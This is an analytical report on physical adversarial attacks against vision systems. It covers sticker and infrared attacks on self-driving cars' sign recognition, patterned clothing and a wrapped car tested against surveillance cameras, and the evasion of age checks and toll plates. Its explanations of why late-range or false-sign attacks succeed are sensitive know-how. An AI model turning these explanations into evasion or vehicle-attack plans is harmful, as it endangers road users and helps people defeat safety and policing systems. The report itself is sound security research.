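| All three | 2 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures measure different things, since such papers mostly measure success by frame and test attacks on known models. The cars ran unfamiliar models alongside a good deal of other software, and the test can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

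Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, so 6.67% is also not the chance that a particular car will miss a particular sign. UC Irvine's announcement said that stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. That is true of the two combinations that worked, but a reader would not guess from it that the other 28 always failed.

Three runs are too few to settle any single case. An attack that hides a sign on half of all drives would fail three times in a row one time in eight, and succeed three times in a row just as often. Together, the 28 failures are much stronger evidence. If each of those combinations had a true success rate of 5% and the runs were independent, the chance of all 84 failing would be only about 1%.

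The cars drove at 5 mph, which probably made hiding harder. At that speed, a car takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 40 metres before a sign, compared with 2.6 seconds at 35 mph, so its camera takes seven times as many pictures of the sign. All the runs were in daylight, so they don't show what happens at night.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that one major reason for the low success rate may be spatial memorisation, the design that keeps a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it.

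Ordinary trackers drop undetected objects much sooner than systems with spatial memory do. In the 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues used settings from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, whose tracker starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. An attack that starts working late can still make such a tracker lose the sign. A late start is useless against a system with spatial memory, because recognizing the sign once anywhere on the approach is enough to keep it on the display.

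For a false sign, the same memory works in the attacker's favour. Suppose there are *n* moments at which the system could recognise a sign. A hiding attack works at moment *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and a false sign passes for a real one with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

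The table shows results for a strong hiding attack, which has a 90% chance of working at each moment, and a weak false sign, which has a 10% chance.

| Moments of possible recognition | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 30 | 4% | 96% |

Over ten moments, the weak false sign succeeds almost twice as often as the strong hiding attack. To succeed on nine drives out of ten, a hiding attack would need to work 99% of the time at each moment, but a false sign only 21%.

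Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, because successes tend to cluster. If all ten always had the same outcome, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. Real drives fall between these extremes, so the 35% for hiding is probably too low and the 65% for the false sign too high.

The calculation also applies to a person walking past a fixed camera. If the monitor sends an alert after a single detection, the walker has to go undetected at every moment. Clothing with a 90% chance of hiding its wearer at each of ten independent moments gets the wearer past without triggering an alert on about 35% of walks. Requiring more detections before an alert reduces false alerts but also makes evasion easier. The figure rises to about 74% if the monitor needs two detections and 93% if it needs three.

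### False signs and misread signs on real cars

Ningfei Wang, the lead author of both studies, told UC Irvine that the memory makes spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". A later test on two commercial cars supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or a logo to people but like a road sign to a detector. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past a picture ten times per scenario, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. After every run, they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs.

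The contrast with 6.67% is what we would expect from the memory, but it doesn't prove that the memory is the cause. The cars may have been different, and the newer attack also transfers much better between models. In tests on image files, it fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average. An older false sign fooled the detector it had been computed on 98.6% of the time, but averaged only 17.0% over all eight. The car tests also had no control, such as a harmless round logo in similar colours, although an ordinary logo would be unlikely to make a car display a 5 km/h limit.

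Ma and colleagues extend the argument about memory to night driving. Their false stop sign fooled the detector in only 47.8% of frames after dark, but they reason that a system with memory would still be fooled every time. That follows as long as the sign fools the detector at some point on each approach. They didn't test this by driving the commercial cars at night.

A false stop sign can cause an unnecessary stop if the car detects it at any moment that leaves time to react, but a sign that works only at close range may be detected too late. In simulation, Ma and colleagues had a car approach each false sign ten times. It never stopped for three older designs and always stopped for the new one. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range. In a physical comparison, one of the older signs worked only from about 15 metres, while the new one worked from as far as 30 metres.

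Six years earlier, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried to make a car misread speed limits. They initially expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to carry over to the car's unknown model, so they screened about 1,500 candidates before printing any. They showed the candidates on a television to a camera at various angles, kept about 100 that another of their models misread from nearly every angle, and chose from those by hand. They printed these at full size, put them up among unaltered signs around a test track in the Negev desert, and drove laps at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours.

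About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The signs were hand-picked, so this rate is a poor guide to how an untested pattern would do. When the car didn't react to an altered sign at all, Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. A study of hiding would have counted that result as a success. When the sign reader froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain, they counted the attack as a success.

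| Study | Aim | What counts as a trial | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Hide a real sign | One drive past the sign | 6.67% |
| Ma and colleagues | Make a false sign appear | One drive past the picture | 97% |
| Morgulis and colleagues | Make the car misread a speed limit | One printed sign over several laps | About 40% |

In both the 2019 test and the NDSS 2025 study, repeating a drive rarely changed the result. Success seems to depend much more on how well the pattern matches the car than on luck during the drive. This is bad for an attacker with a single untested pattern, but one who can test many patterns on the same model of car beforehand can keep those that work.

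### Where on the road a miss matters

Seeing a sign on the display is still one step short of the car's behaviour. Whether a self-driving car stops in time depends on where along the approach it misses the sign. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s², this comes to about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. The car has to recognise the sign before it gets that close. If it does, it doesn't matter that it missed the sign from further away.

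The 2023 simulations tested this directly. Wang and colleagues used their road footage to measure how often each detector found a printed sign at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a route planner and brakes driving towards a stop sign, and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. They ran each attack ten times at each speed.

None of the published attacks made a car run the stop line, because they worked mainly at long range. Under one of them, YOLOv3 still detected the stop sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to start braking.

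The team then recomputed the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for stopping. This raised the average share of frames in which YOLOv5 missed the sign from 41.0% to 62.3%. The effect on driving was much larger. The car now ran the stop line in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all of them at 35 mph. At 25 mph it did so in only 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment to the pattern. A faster car has to recognise the sign from further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. This is another reason to suspect that tests at 5 mph understate the risk.

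An average over frames can hide the difference between a harmless attack and a dangerous one. The same study pasted the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues onto pedestrians in street videos, along with a version recomputed for the distances that matter. The results against YOLOv5 were:

| T-shirt pattern | Frames missed, average over nine distance bands | Frames missed, 10–20 m | Collisions at 25 mph | Collisions at 30 mph | Collisions at 35 mph |
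|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 27% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Recomputed | 56% | 68% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The two patterns are almost equally effective by the usual measure, but at 25 mph one never caused a collision and the other caused a collision in seven out of ten runs. There is no collision rate for a plain shirt, so these results compare the patterns only with each other and don't show how much either adds to ordinary misses. They do show that an older attack can cause system failures without any redesign, at least in simulation.

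The older stop-sign attacks failed partly because the simulated car braked hard. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to a gentler 3.4 m/s², a car at 35 mph needed about 36 metres to stop. The original YOLOv5 attack then made the car run the stop line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, the attack never made the car run the line under either setting.

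Deleting detections at random may make the simulated car seem safer than a real one. A tracker that drops a sign after six misses in a row will rarely lose it if misses are independent from frame to frame. At a miss rate of 60%, any six consecutive frames have a less than 5% chance of all being misses. Real misses come in runs, so a real tracker would probably lose the sign more often at the same average miss rate.

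Errors on individual frames may not show how a car will drive, which is a good argument for testing on hardware, where the car's own movement determines what its camera sees next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for hardware tests for this reason. Simulation is still the usual compromise. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) count a badly placed bounding box as a successful attack on a frame, but they also check whether a simulated car stops at the patched sign.

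Some newer driving systems use a single model to turn camera images into a planned path, so they have no separate sign or pedestrian detector whose misses could be counted. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a printed-style patch on four such planners in simulation. On one recorded drive, the patch had a 100% success rate against all four, but for two of them this meant a rise in collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, and for a third from 8.3% to 25.0%. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so each rise may amount to two more collisions in 12 cases.

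A control patch with a random texture also scored 100% on the success measure against one planner, but it changed none of the collision rates. The control showed both that the success measure was flawed and that the computed pattern mattered.

### A pattern of light that drivers can't see

The stickers and pictures described above are visible to anyone who looks at the sign. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025, presented at NDSS 2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues instead used near-infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors detect unless a filter blocks it. They argue that carmakers often leave the filter out because it costs money and makes the camera worse in the dark. Using equipment that cost less than $50, they projected a pattern onto a sign, and the sign still looked normal to a driver.

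Outdoors, with a stationary camera, 80% to 100% of the patterns worked, depending on the attack's goal. From a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, the attacks worked in about 80% to 99% of frames.

Zimmer and colleagues mounted a camera module without an infrared filter in a car and ran their own models on the footage, not a commercial sign reader. Their results should therefore be compared with the 51.6% from the earlier papers, not with the 6.67% from whole cars. In attacks meant to hide the sign, the detector missed it in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h. It still found the sign in at least one frame out of seven, so a system that remembers a sign after detecting it in a single frame would have had many chances to register it.

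Misreading may be more robust. In the best run, the model gave the intended wrong answer in all but one of 163 frames. Zimmer and colleagues reasonably conclude that a defence that looks for sudden changes between frames would have little to detect. The behaviour of a sign reader with a memory is harder to predict. If it keeps the first sign it recognises, the wrong reading would probably stay on the display for the rest of the approach. If a later reading can replace an earlier one, the outcome might depend on when the single correct frame occurs.

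The attack also needs dim surroundings. In digital tests on German speed limit signs, a model misread signs as the lowest limit 96% of the time at 10 lux, which is close to darkness, and 5% of the time at 5,000 lux. The outdoor tests were done at about 1,000 lux. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested their commercial cars at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, where the infrared equipment would probably have had no effect. Nobody has yet tried the infrared attack on a commercial car at dusk, when it would be much more likely to work.

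## Tests on surveillance cameras in use

Tests on surveillance products are fewer and less formal than tests on cars, because only the operator of a police camera can see whether its software detected someone, while any driver can see on the dashboard whether a car has read an altered sign. Most of the surveillance tests come from journalists, artists and people who sell the patterns.

### Shop-bought clothes and a home camera

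A home camera is the easiest surveillance product to test because the tester can own one and receive its alerts. A journalist in Paris did this for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, setting up a camera from Imou, a brand popular in Europe, to notify her phone whenever it detected a person. She walked past it in ordinary clothes and then in products from five makers of patterned clothing, priced from $8 for a mask to $770 for the most expensive garment. She also tried glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light, which some devices use to map a face.

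| What she wore | Camera's person alert | Pose-estimation program | Phone's face unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned garments | No alert | Still detected her | No result given |
| Infrared-blocking glasses | Alert sent | No result given | Failed to unlock |

She names two makers whose garments all got past the camera, but gives no separate results for the other three.

A pose-estimation program works out the body's position from joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees. A shirt leaves many of these in view, which may be why the clothes didn't work against the program. But the journalist ran the program on a webcam, probably at closer range, so the camera and the distance may also have made a difference.

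The results for the glasses are easier to explain. Person alerts don't depend on the face, so glasses hide very little of what the camera uses to detect someone. The iPhone's face unlock depends on infrared light, which the glasses block, and a colleague's Windows computer also failed to recognise him when he wore them. A watch-list camera that works in daylight with visible light might not be affected. The glasses only kept owners out of their own devices and didn't let anyone into someone else's. Some ordinary sunglasses also block infrared.

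The clothing test had one wearer and no control garment, and the review doesn't say how many walks were made. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain why the camera missed all four garments. If it ordinarily missed one walk in five, and the misses were independent, it would miss four in a row only about once in 600 tries. A shared cause other than the clothing is harder to rule out. Many home cameras pause after an alert to avoid flooding the owner's phone, so a second walk soon after the first may produce no alert whatever the walker is wearing. Another walk in plain clothes at the end would have checked this.

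Any loud print might also have worked as well as a computed one. That seems less likely, because garments in random colours rarely hid the wearer in the research tests, though those tests used different detectors.

### A model taken out of a camera

Most attackers have to guess which model a camera uses. Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, extracted models from real cameras for a project called noRecognition. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that one of them was the model file on cameras made by Flock Safety. Flock's cameras read number plates in thousands of American communities. Having the file makes a white-box attack on a deployed model possible instead of a black-box one, at least for that version of the software.

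Swearingen trained a program to generate patterns, try them on detectors and adjust them when the detectors still found the person. His early ideas, including shirts printed with text or with dozens of human faces, did not work, and he settled on dense geometric patterns. By August 2026 he had run 31.7 million tests, all digital, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026).

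*DarkCogswell* (2026), from the amateur radio blog hamradio.my, reports results for a person detector extracted from a deployed camera, probably the Flock model. In simulation, clothes covering the whole body hid people from this detector in 148 of 240 evaluations (61.7%), compared with 90% for the open version of YOLOv5.

The gap between these two rates suggests that a pattern made for an open model may work less well on a product built from the same family. The camera's detector also seems to be a version of YOLOv5, yet it was considerably harder to fool, even for someone who had the file. Its maker may have trained it on its own footage, which would fit the earlier suggestion that such training offers some protection. But the blog doesn't establish that the same patterns produced both rates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

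As a good control, the project compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size and subtracts the black garment's success rate. However, the 61.7% figure is 148 divided by 240 with nothing subtracted, so it includes people whom plain black clothes would also have hidden. To take two invented rates, if black clothes hid 10% of people in the same test, the pattern would add about 52 percentage points, but if they hid 40%, it would add only about 22. The project also evaluates patterns on people it did not use to compute them, which guards against a pattern that works only on a few people. When a program tries millions of patterns, though, there is a real danger that one scores well by chance, and testing on new people guards against this only if the final 240 evaluations played no part in choosing the winner.

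According to TechSpot, Swearingen told TechCrunch that his program had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tested. This could mean one pattern that beats all 11 or different patterns for different algorithms. He told Fast Company that beating a single model was "a solved problem" for him, and that he was still searching for one pattern that works across many. Someone walking through a city needs a pattern that works across many models, because they pass many cameras and can't change shirts for each.

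TechSpot linked the 11 algorithms to software in Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI. Kymberlee Price, who sits on the review board of the security conference where Swearingen spoke, wrote more precisely in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)* that he was testing patterns against the same model architectures that run inside such products. An architecture is only a network's layout before training, so a pattern that works on an open model may still fail on a product that shares its architecture.

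### The wrapped Toyota

On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen said one of his patterns had worked against a complete product, a Flock camera. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern and driven it past the camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops noted in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

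A single pass is weak evidence about how often a camera will miss a car. If a car passes *n* times and the camera never logs it, the highest logging rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is

$$a_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After one pass without a log entry, the upper limit on the camera's detection rate is 95%. A camera that logs the wrapped car on 19 of 20 passes could still happen to miss it in a single demonstration. Ten passes without a log entry would lower the limit to 26%, and thirty would lower it to about 10%.

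In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* described Donut Media's tests in more detail, and the results were less impressive than the August announcement had suggested. Without the wrap, the camera's software was over 90% confident that the Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the wrap had to push the score below that. When the wrap covered only the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the wrap appeared to have no effect. Carscoops attributed this to other cues, such as the wheels and the car's heat. When the team also covered the windows, the camera failed to trigger.

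The comparison with the bare car makes it less likely that the result was an ordinary camera error. Such errors are common on some of these cameras. Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. With error rates that high, an unread plate would not be evidence that a wrap worked.

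The test doesn't show whether the camera missed the car because of the pattern or because the windows were covered. Wrapping the windows added more pattern, but it also hid the glass, which is one of the most recognisable parts of a car. Testing the same car in plain vinyl, with its windows covered, would have shown which mattered. The team also kept changing the car until the camera missed it, so they needed to repeat the final test to establish a success rate.

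The 75% threshold also makes this camera easier to evade, because a wrap that only lowers the score from 90% to 70% will get past it.

The August and September accounts also differ on whether the camera saves an image of the car. In August, Carscoops and Bitdefender wrote that the camera had recorded the car but its software had not classified or logged it. If Swearingen's September description is right, the camera saves no photograph of a car that scores below 75%. After a crime, an investigator could look through a recording and find the car by eye, since this one would be easy to recognise, but would have nothing to search if no image had been saved.

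Police use some Flock cameras to look for people as well as cars. 404 Media reported that officers can type a description and have the company's AI pick out relevant footage. The test with the Yaris measured only whether the camera triggered on a vehicle, so it does not show whether a patterned hoodie would keep its wearer out of such a search.

### A shirt for cameras nobody can inspect

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed a patterned shirt in response to new police cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy subway stop. They are the city's first police-run cameras that recognise objects. The police won't disclose which model they use, so Weckert used YOLO to compute his pattern, guessing that the cameras might run some version of it.

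In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports seeing the shirt work on Weckert's own camera. A screen showed a green box around Koebler with the word "PERSON". The box vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he pulled it away, and vanished again when he put it back. An ordinary detection miss would be unlikely to coincide with the shirt both times.

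Koebler's test doesn't rule out that the shirt worked by covering him, because he didn't repeat it with a plain shirt. He also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so the test was closer to the 2019 test of a printed board than to the later tests of clothes on people walking.

Weckert told Koebler that the shirt works on YOLO but that he can't be sure it works on the police cameras. Even if those cameras run YOLO, the shirt might not defeat all their functions. Weckert objects, among other things, that they can detect someone lying on the ground and alert the police, which could affect homeless people. A system could do this with pose estimation, the kind of program that still detected Mozilla's tester in her patterned clothes. It is unclear which model the Berlin cameras use and whether they use pose estimation.

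### Schneier's objection and the makers' replies

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the clothes a cool idea but worried that they were mostly "security theater", his term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology," he wrote. Even a tested garment might stop working when the software changes, he added, and he didn't want people to rely on it by mistake. He was responding to a Guardian report that included interviews with several makers that summer.

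Some of those makers promise less than Schneier's objection might suggest. Daniel Preuß of the German label Urban Privacy said that no garment can guarantee immunity from surveillance, according to Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026), which drew on the Guardian's interviews. But he argued that the label's prints make people much harder to identify, because face recognition systems "freak out when they see multiple faces at once". Swearingen's failed shirts with dozens of faces are a reason to doubt this, but they aren't a direct test of Urban Privacy's designs. A print that fails to hide a body from a person detector might still confuse a face recognition system.

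The Italian clothing label Cap_able tests its clothes on YOLO, so its evidence has the same gap as Weckert's. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported that NtechLab, which sells face recognition, says its system works despite Cap_able's garments. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims.

Other defenders of the clothes care less about whether they work. Weckert wants his shirt to teach people about surveillance and show them that they can resist it. Vargas (2026) judged in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak* that such clothing works better as a privacy statement than as reliable protection. This is a fair defence of a shirt as protest, but it doesn't address Schneier's concern about people who wear one expecting not to be detected.

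Schneier's point about software updates is also sound, and Weckert intends to respond by releasing a new pattern with every new version of YOLO. But a new research model doesn't necessarily reach installed cameras. If the file Swearingen took from Flock's cameras is typical, some products still use a model family from 2020, and a pattern that beats it could keep working for years. The wearer can't tell when it stops working, because a maker can change a camera's software remotely without changing how the camera looks.

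The publicity also differs from what the tests measured. Schneier's title, Preuß's remarks and the title of Swearingen's conference talk are about face recognition, but the clothing tests by Mozilla and Weckert measured person detection, and the Toyota test measured vehicle detection. Swearingen treats detecting a person and recognising a face as different problems in Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. A shirt that stops a camera's person alert may not prevent a match if another system detects the face directly. None of these tests put a patterned garment in front of a working watch-list camera.

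### Why independent tests are rare

Anyone can buy a home camera, but an outsider usually can't buy a police system or see its alerts. Without the operator's help, a tester who walks past a police camera can't tell whether the system detected them. Operators have little reason to help, because a published failure would embarrass the buyer and intruders could learn from it what to try.

Relations between vendors and testers can be poor even when evasion isn't the issue. IPVM, an independent company that tests surveillance equipment, does its license plate reader tests outdoors. A spokesperson for the vendor Flock told a Texas newspaper that IPVM had tested the readers in an indoor lab and that such results would mean little. The spokesperson later wrote to the paper to correct the statement.

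Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their models to resist them. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking his best results. Fast Company reported that each garment in the first run would carry a pattern generated for one person. If so, even a careful test of one hoodie would provide only indirect evidence about the others, and a tester would need to sample many of them.

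Successes also get more publicity than failures. Suppose forty people each film themselves walking once past a camera that detects nine out of ten people in patterned clothes (invented numbers). About four will go undetected. If only those four post their videos, viewers will see only successes, even though the clothes usually fail. Sellers also have a financial reason to announce successes first. Swearingen launched a crowdfunding campaign with a $5,000 goal in the week of the Def Con announcement, and by 4 September it had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers, according to rawveg. Donut Media's tests did include the attempt that failed, but the public learned of it weeks after hearing of the success.

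A much better test would cost little. Several people could walk past a camera whose alerts the tester can read, wearing a patterned garment, one of the same cut in random colours, or plain clothes, in random order. Thirty walks per person in each outfit, at a few distances, would take a few days. Makers who want to keep their best patterns secret could lend the clothes to a tester in confidence, much as security researchers privately report a flaw to a company before publishing it.

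## What cheap evasion costs and what evaders do

Even a pattern that had passed a careful test would be only one way to get past a camera, and most of the others are older and simpler. Whether anyone chooses the pattern depends on how much it costs compared with the alternatives.

### What "cheap" includes

A printed sheet costs very little, but an evader also needs skill, computing power, and access to a camera for testing, and risks attracting attention from people nearby and facing the consequences of a failed attempt. The table compares a pattern with a plain hood or mask on each of these factors.

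| Cost | Pattern the evader computes | Patterned garment from a shop | Hood or mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Low for a printed sheet or shirt | $8 to $770 for the items in Mozilla's test | A few dollars, or nothing if already owned |
| Skill | Programming and some knowledge of detectors | None | None |
| Computing | Varies widely, up to millions of tests in Swearingen's project | The maker pays | None |
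| Access for testing | Needs the target camera or a similar model | Needs the target camera, since the maker may have used a different model | Matters less, because a covered face gives any model less to compare |
| A failed attempt | An alert, and clothing that is hard to explain | The same | An alert, but cold weather or illness may explain the covering |
| Attention from people | Usually high | Usually high | Low on a winter street, high in a bank |

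A hood or mask hides the face and is cheaper and easier to use than patterned glasses, makeup or face paint in nearly every respect. Plain masks caused many failed matches in the 2020 tests. A hood does little against a system that detects whole people, and the simple alternatives there are a plain board, a blanket or a route outside the camera's view.

Low cost doesn't settle the choice if the pattern works more often. Suppose an evader gains *V* by succeeding and loses *F* by failing, and each method has a preparation cost *C* and a chance of success *s*. The average gain from one attempt is *sV* − (1 − *s*)*F* − *C*, so the pattern is the better choice when

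$$(s_{\text{pattern}}-s_{\text{simple}})(V+F)>C_{\text{pattern}}-C_{\text{simple}}$$

If the pattern costs $300 more and raises the chance of success from 30% to 40% (invented numbers), it is worth buying only when *V* and *F* add up to more than $3,000. That might be true for a thief after $50,000 worth of copper cable, but it would not be for a driver dodging a toll. The thief would first have to know that the pattern works better on that camera, which is hard to find out without testing it there.

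### The case that real attackers keep it simple

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack AI systems in practice choose the cheapest method that works, which is rarely the kind researchers study. An attacker with access to a model's internals can use gradients to find the small changes to an input that most increase the model's error. Researchers computed many of the patches and clothes described above this way. Four of the paper's six authors worked for technology or security companies.

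Their main evidence comes from phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave them records from a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to spot such pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of them and stopped when they had found 100 that someone might have designed to evade it. Of these, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 used cropping. Some left out the name or logo. Phishers have used tricks like these, which don't require gradients, for decades.

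However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would exclude any computed attack good enough to make the detector confidently accept a page. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

A 2021 contest shows how hard it is to measure the effort an attack takes. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, and ties went to the team that had queried the detectors least. Four teams got every page past every detector, but query counts and finishing dates rank their attacks differently. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on the last day, while one person working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982. The winners spent part of the contest waiting to see how others did, so their finishing date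 overstates how long they worked. Both the winners and the solo contestant relied on their knowledge of web pages. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that of 88 recent security papers on attacks and defences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious mark in common, rather than computing the attack. A popular evasion shirt is weak in this respect because every copy carries the same print.

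### Objections to the argument

A phisher loses almost nothing when a page fails, so guessing makes sense, whereas an intruder may get only one try at passing a camera and so has more reason to prepare carefully. But phishers can test their work far more easily than intruders can, and most still don't seem to bother with computed attacks, so the comparison gives some support to Apruzzese's view of cameras too.

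An attacker can also compute a pattern without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, tests them and keeps the best. Swearingen's program works in a broadly similar way. So the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients could be true even if some of them wear computed patterns.

More importantly, the person wearing a pattern doesn't have to compute anything. One skilled person can do the work once and sell the result to thousands of people with no skill, as happened with much other hacking software. Swearingen's backers paid for a garment and didn't have to learn machine learning. This removes most of the need for skill and computing on which the argument depends, though the garment can still fail and still attracts attention.

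Apruzzese and colleagues write that they can't be certain the pages they examined were made without gradients, since only the attacker could confirm it. On a conference poster, they add that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". A more recent paper on network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), also says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites work by Apruzzese's group for this, so it adds little independent support.

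There is better evidence that people evade AI systems by some means. In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with AI in industry and found signs that this happens in practice.

### Children and age checks

Some of the best-known recent cases involve children. Many websites now estimate a user's age from a picture of their face, and Britain has required stricter age checks on various sites since July 2025. *The Online Safety Act*, a 2026 report by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, found that 46% of children think age checks are easy to get around and 17% think they are difficult. The survey covered 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents (Euronews, 2026). One mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and the check accepted him as 15.

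The age check might have read the 12-year-old as 15 even without the moustache. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that facial age estimation had an average error of 3.08 years in NIST's tests, which is about the size of the error here. A second attempt without the moustache would have served as a control.

The story also doesn't show how common the trick is. In AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*, the trade association for companies that sell age checks points out that drawn-on facial hair came up only in the focus groups and not in the survey figures. AVPA has an obvious interest in playing down such cases, but Internet Matters confirmed this to it. The survey does show how children usually get around age checks:

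| Method | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Any method | 32% |
| Entering a false date of birth | 13% |
| Using someone else's login | 9% |
| Using someone else's device | 8% |
| Using a VPN, which hides where the user is | 7% |

None of the four listed methods requires fooling a model that looks at faces. A site that lets users type in their own date of birth isn't checking their age, so the rule is badly designed. Among parents, 26% had let their child get around a check, and 17% had actively helped.

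In July 2025, as the new British rules took effect, people posted demonstrations in which an adult character from the video game *Death Stranding* passed a face check on the chat service Discord, according to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*. The age model may have worked correctly, because the character does look like an adult, but the rest of the system did not establish that a live person was in front of the camera. AVPA argues that a good liveness check would stop both cartoon characters and drawn moustaches. That is plausible for a character on a screen, but a liveness check alone gives no grounds to reject a boy with a drawn moustache, because he is a live person.

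### Hidden number plates

Toll roads provide much better figures. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) photographs number plates at its bridges and tunnels and bills drivers without an electronic tag. Streetsblog (2024) published the number of crossings the MTA could not bill. The percentages below are shares of all crossings.

| Reason for no bill | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate obstructed | 759,134 (0.26%) | 1,971,695 (0.59%) |
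| Temporary or fraudulent plate | 323,565 (0.11%) | 988,218 (0.29%) |
| No name or address on record for the plate | 482,491 (0.17%) | 1,447,304 (0.43%) |
| All crossings | 292.4 million | 335.6 million |

The share of crossings with obstructed plates rose from about one in 385 to one in 170 in four years. Dirt is unlikely to explain the increase, though some of the plates were presumably just dirty or behind a bicycle rack. The number of obstructed plates then fell by 3.9% in 2024, as the authorities stepped up enforcement, according to Newsday. Newsday also reported that Suffolk County, on Long Island, could not bill 19,763 red-light camera tickets in one year because of obstructed plates, 8% more than in 2019.

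Hidden and fake plates cost the MTA an average of $42 million a year over seven years, according to its *The Policy Brief* (2026). That is about 1.7% of the $2.5 billion it collected in tolls in 2024. By February 2026, a task force had towed 6,774 vehicles whose owners owed $60.8 million in tolls and fees. That is about $9,000 per vehicle, so many of the drivers had probably been evading tolls for a long time.

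If a plate is obstructed, training can't help a model read the characters missing from the picture. If the plate is fake, the camera may read it perfectly, but the number doesn't lead to the driver. An even simpler method is to leave the plate alone and ignore the bill, which better cameras can't prevent. Drivers owed more than $202 million on mailed toll bills in 2024, almost five times the average yearly loss from hidden and fake plates, although some of them did not know about the bill or could not afford it.

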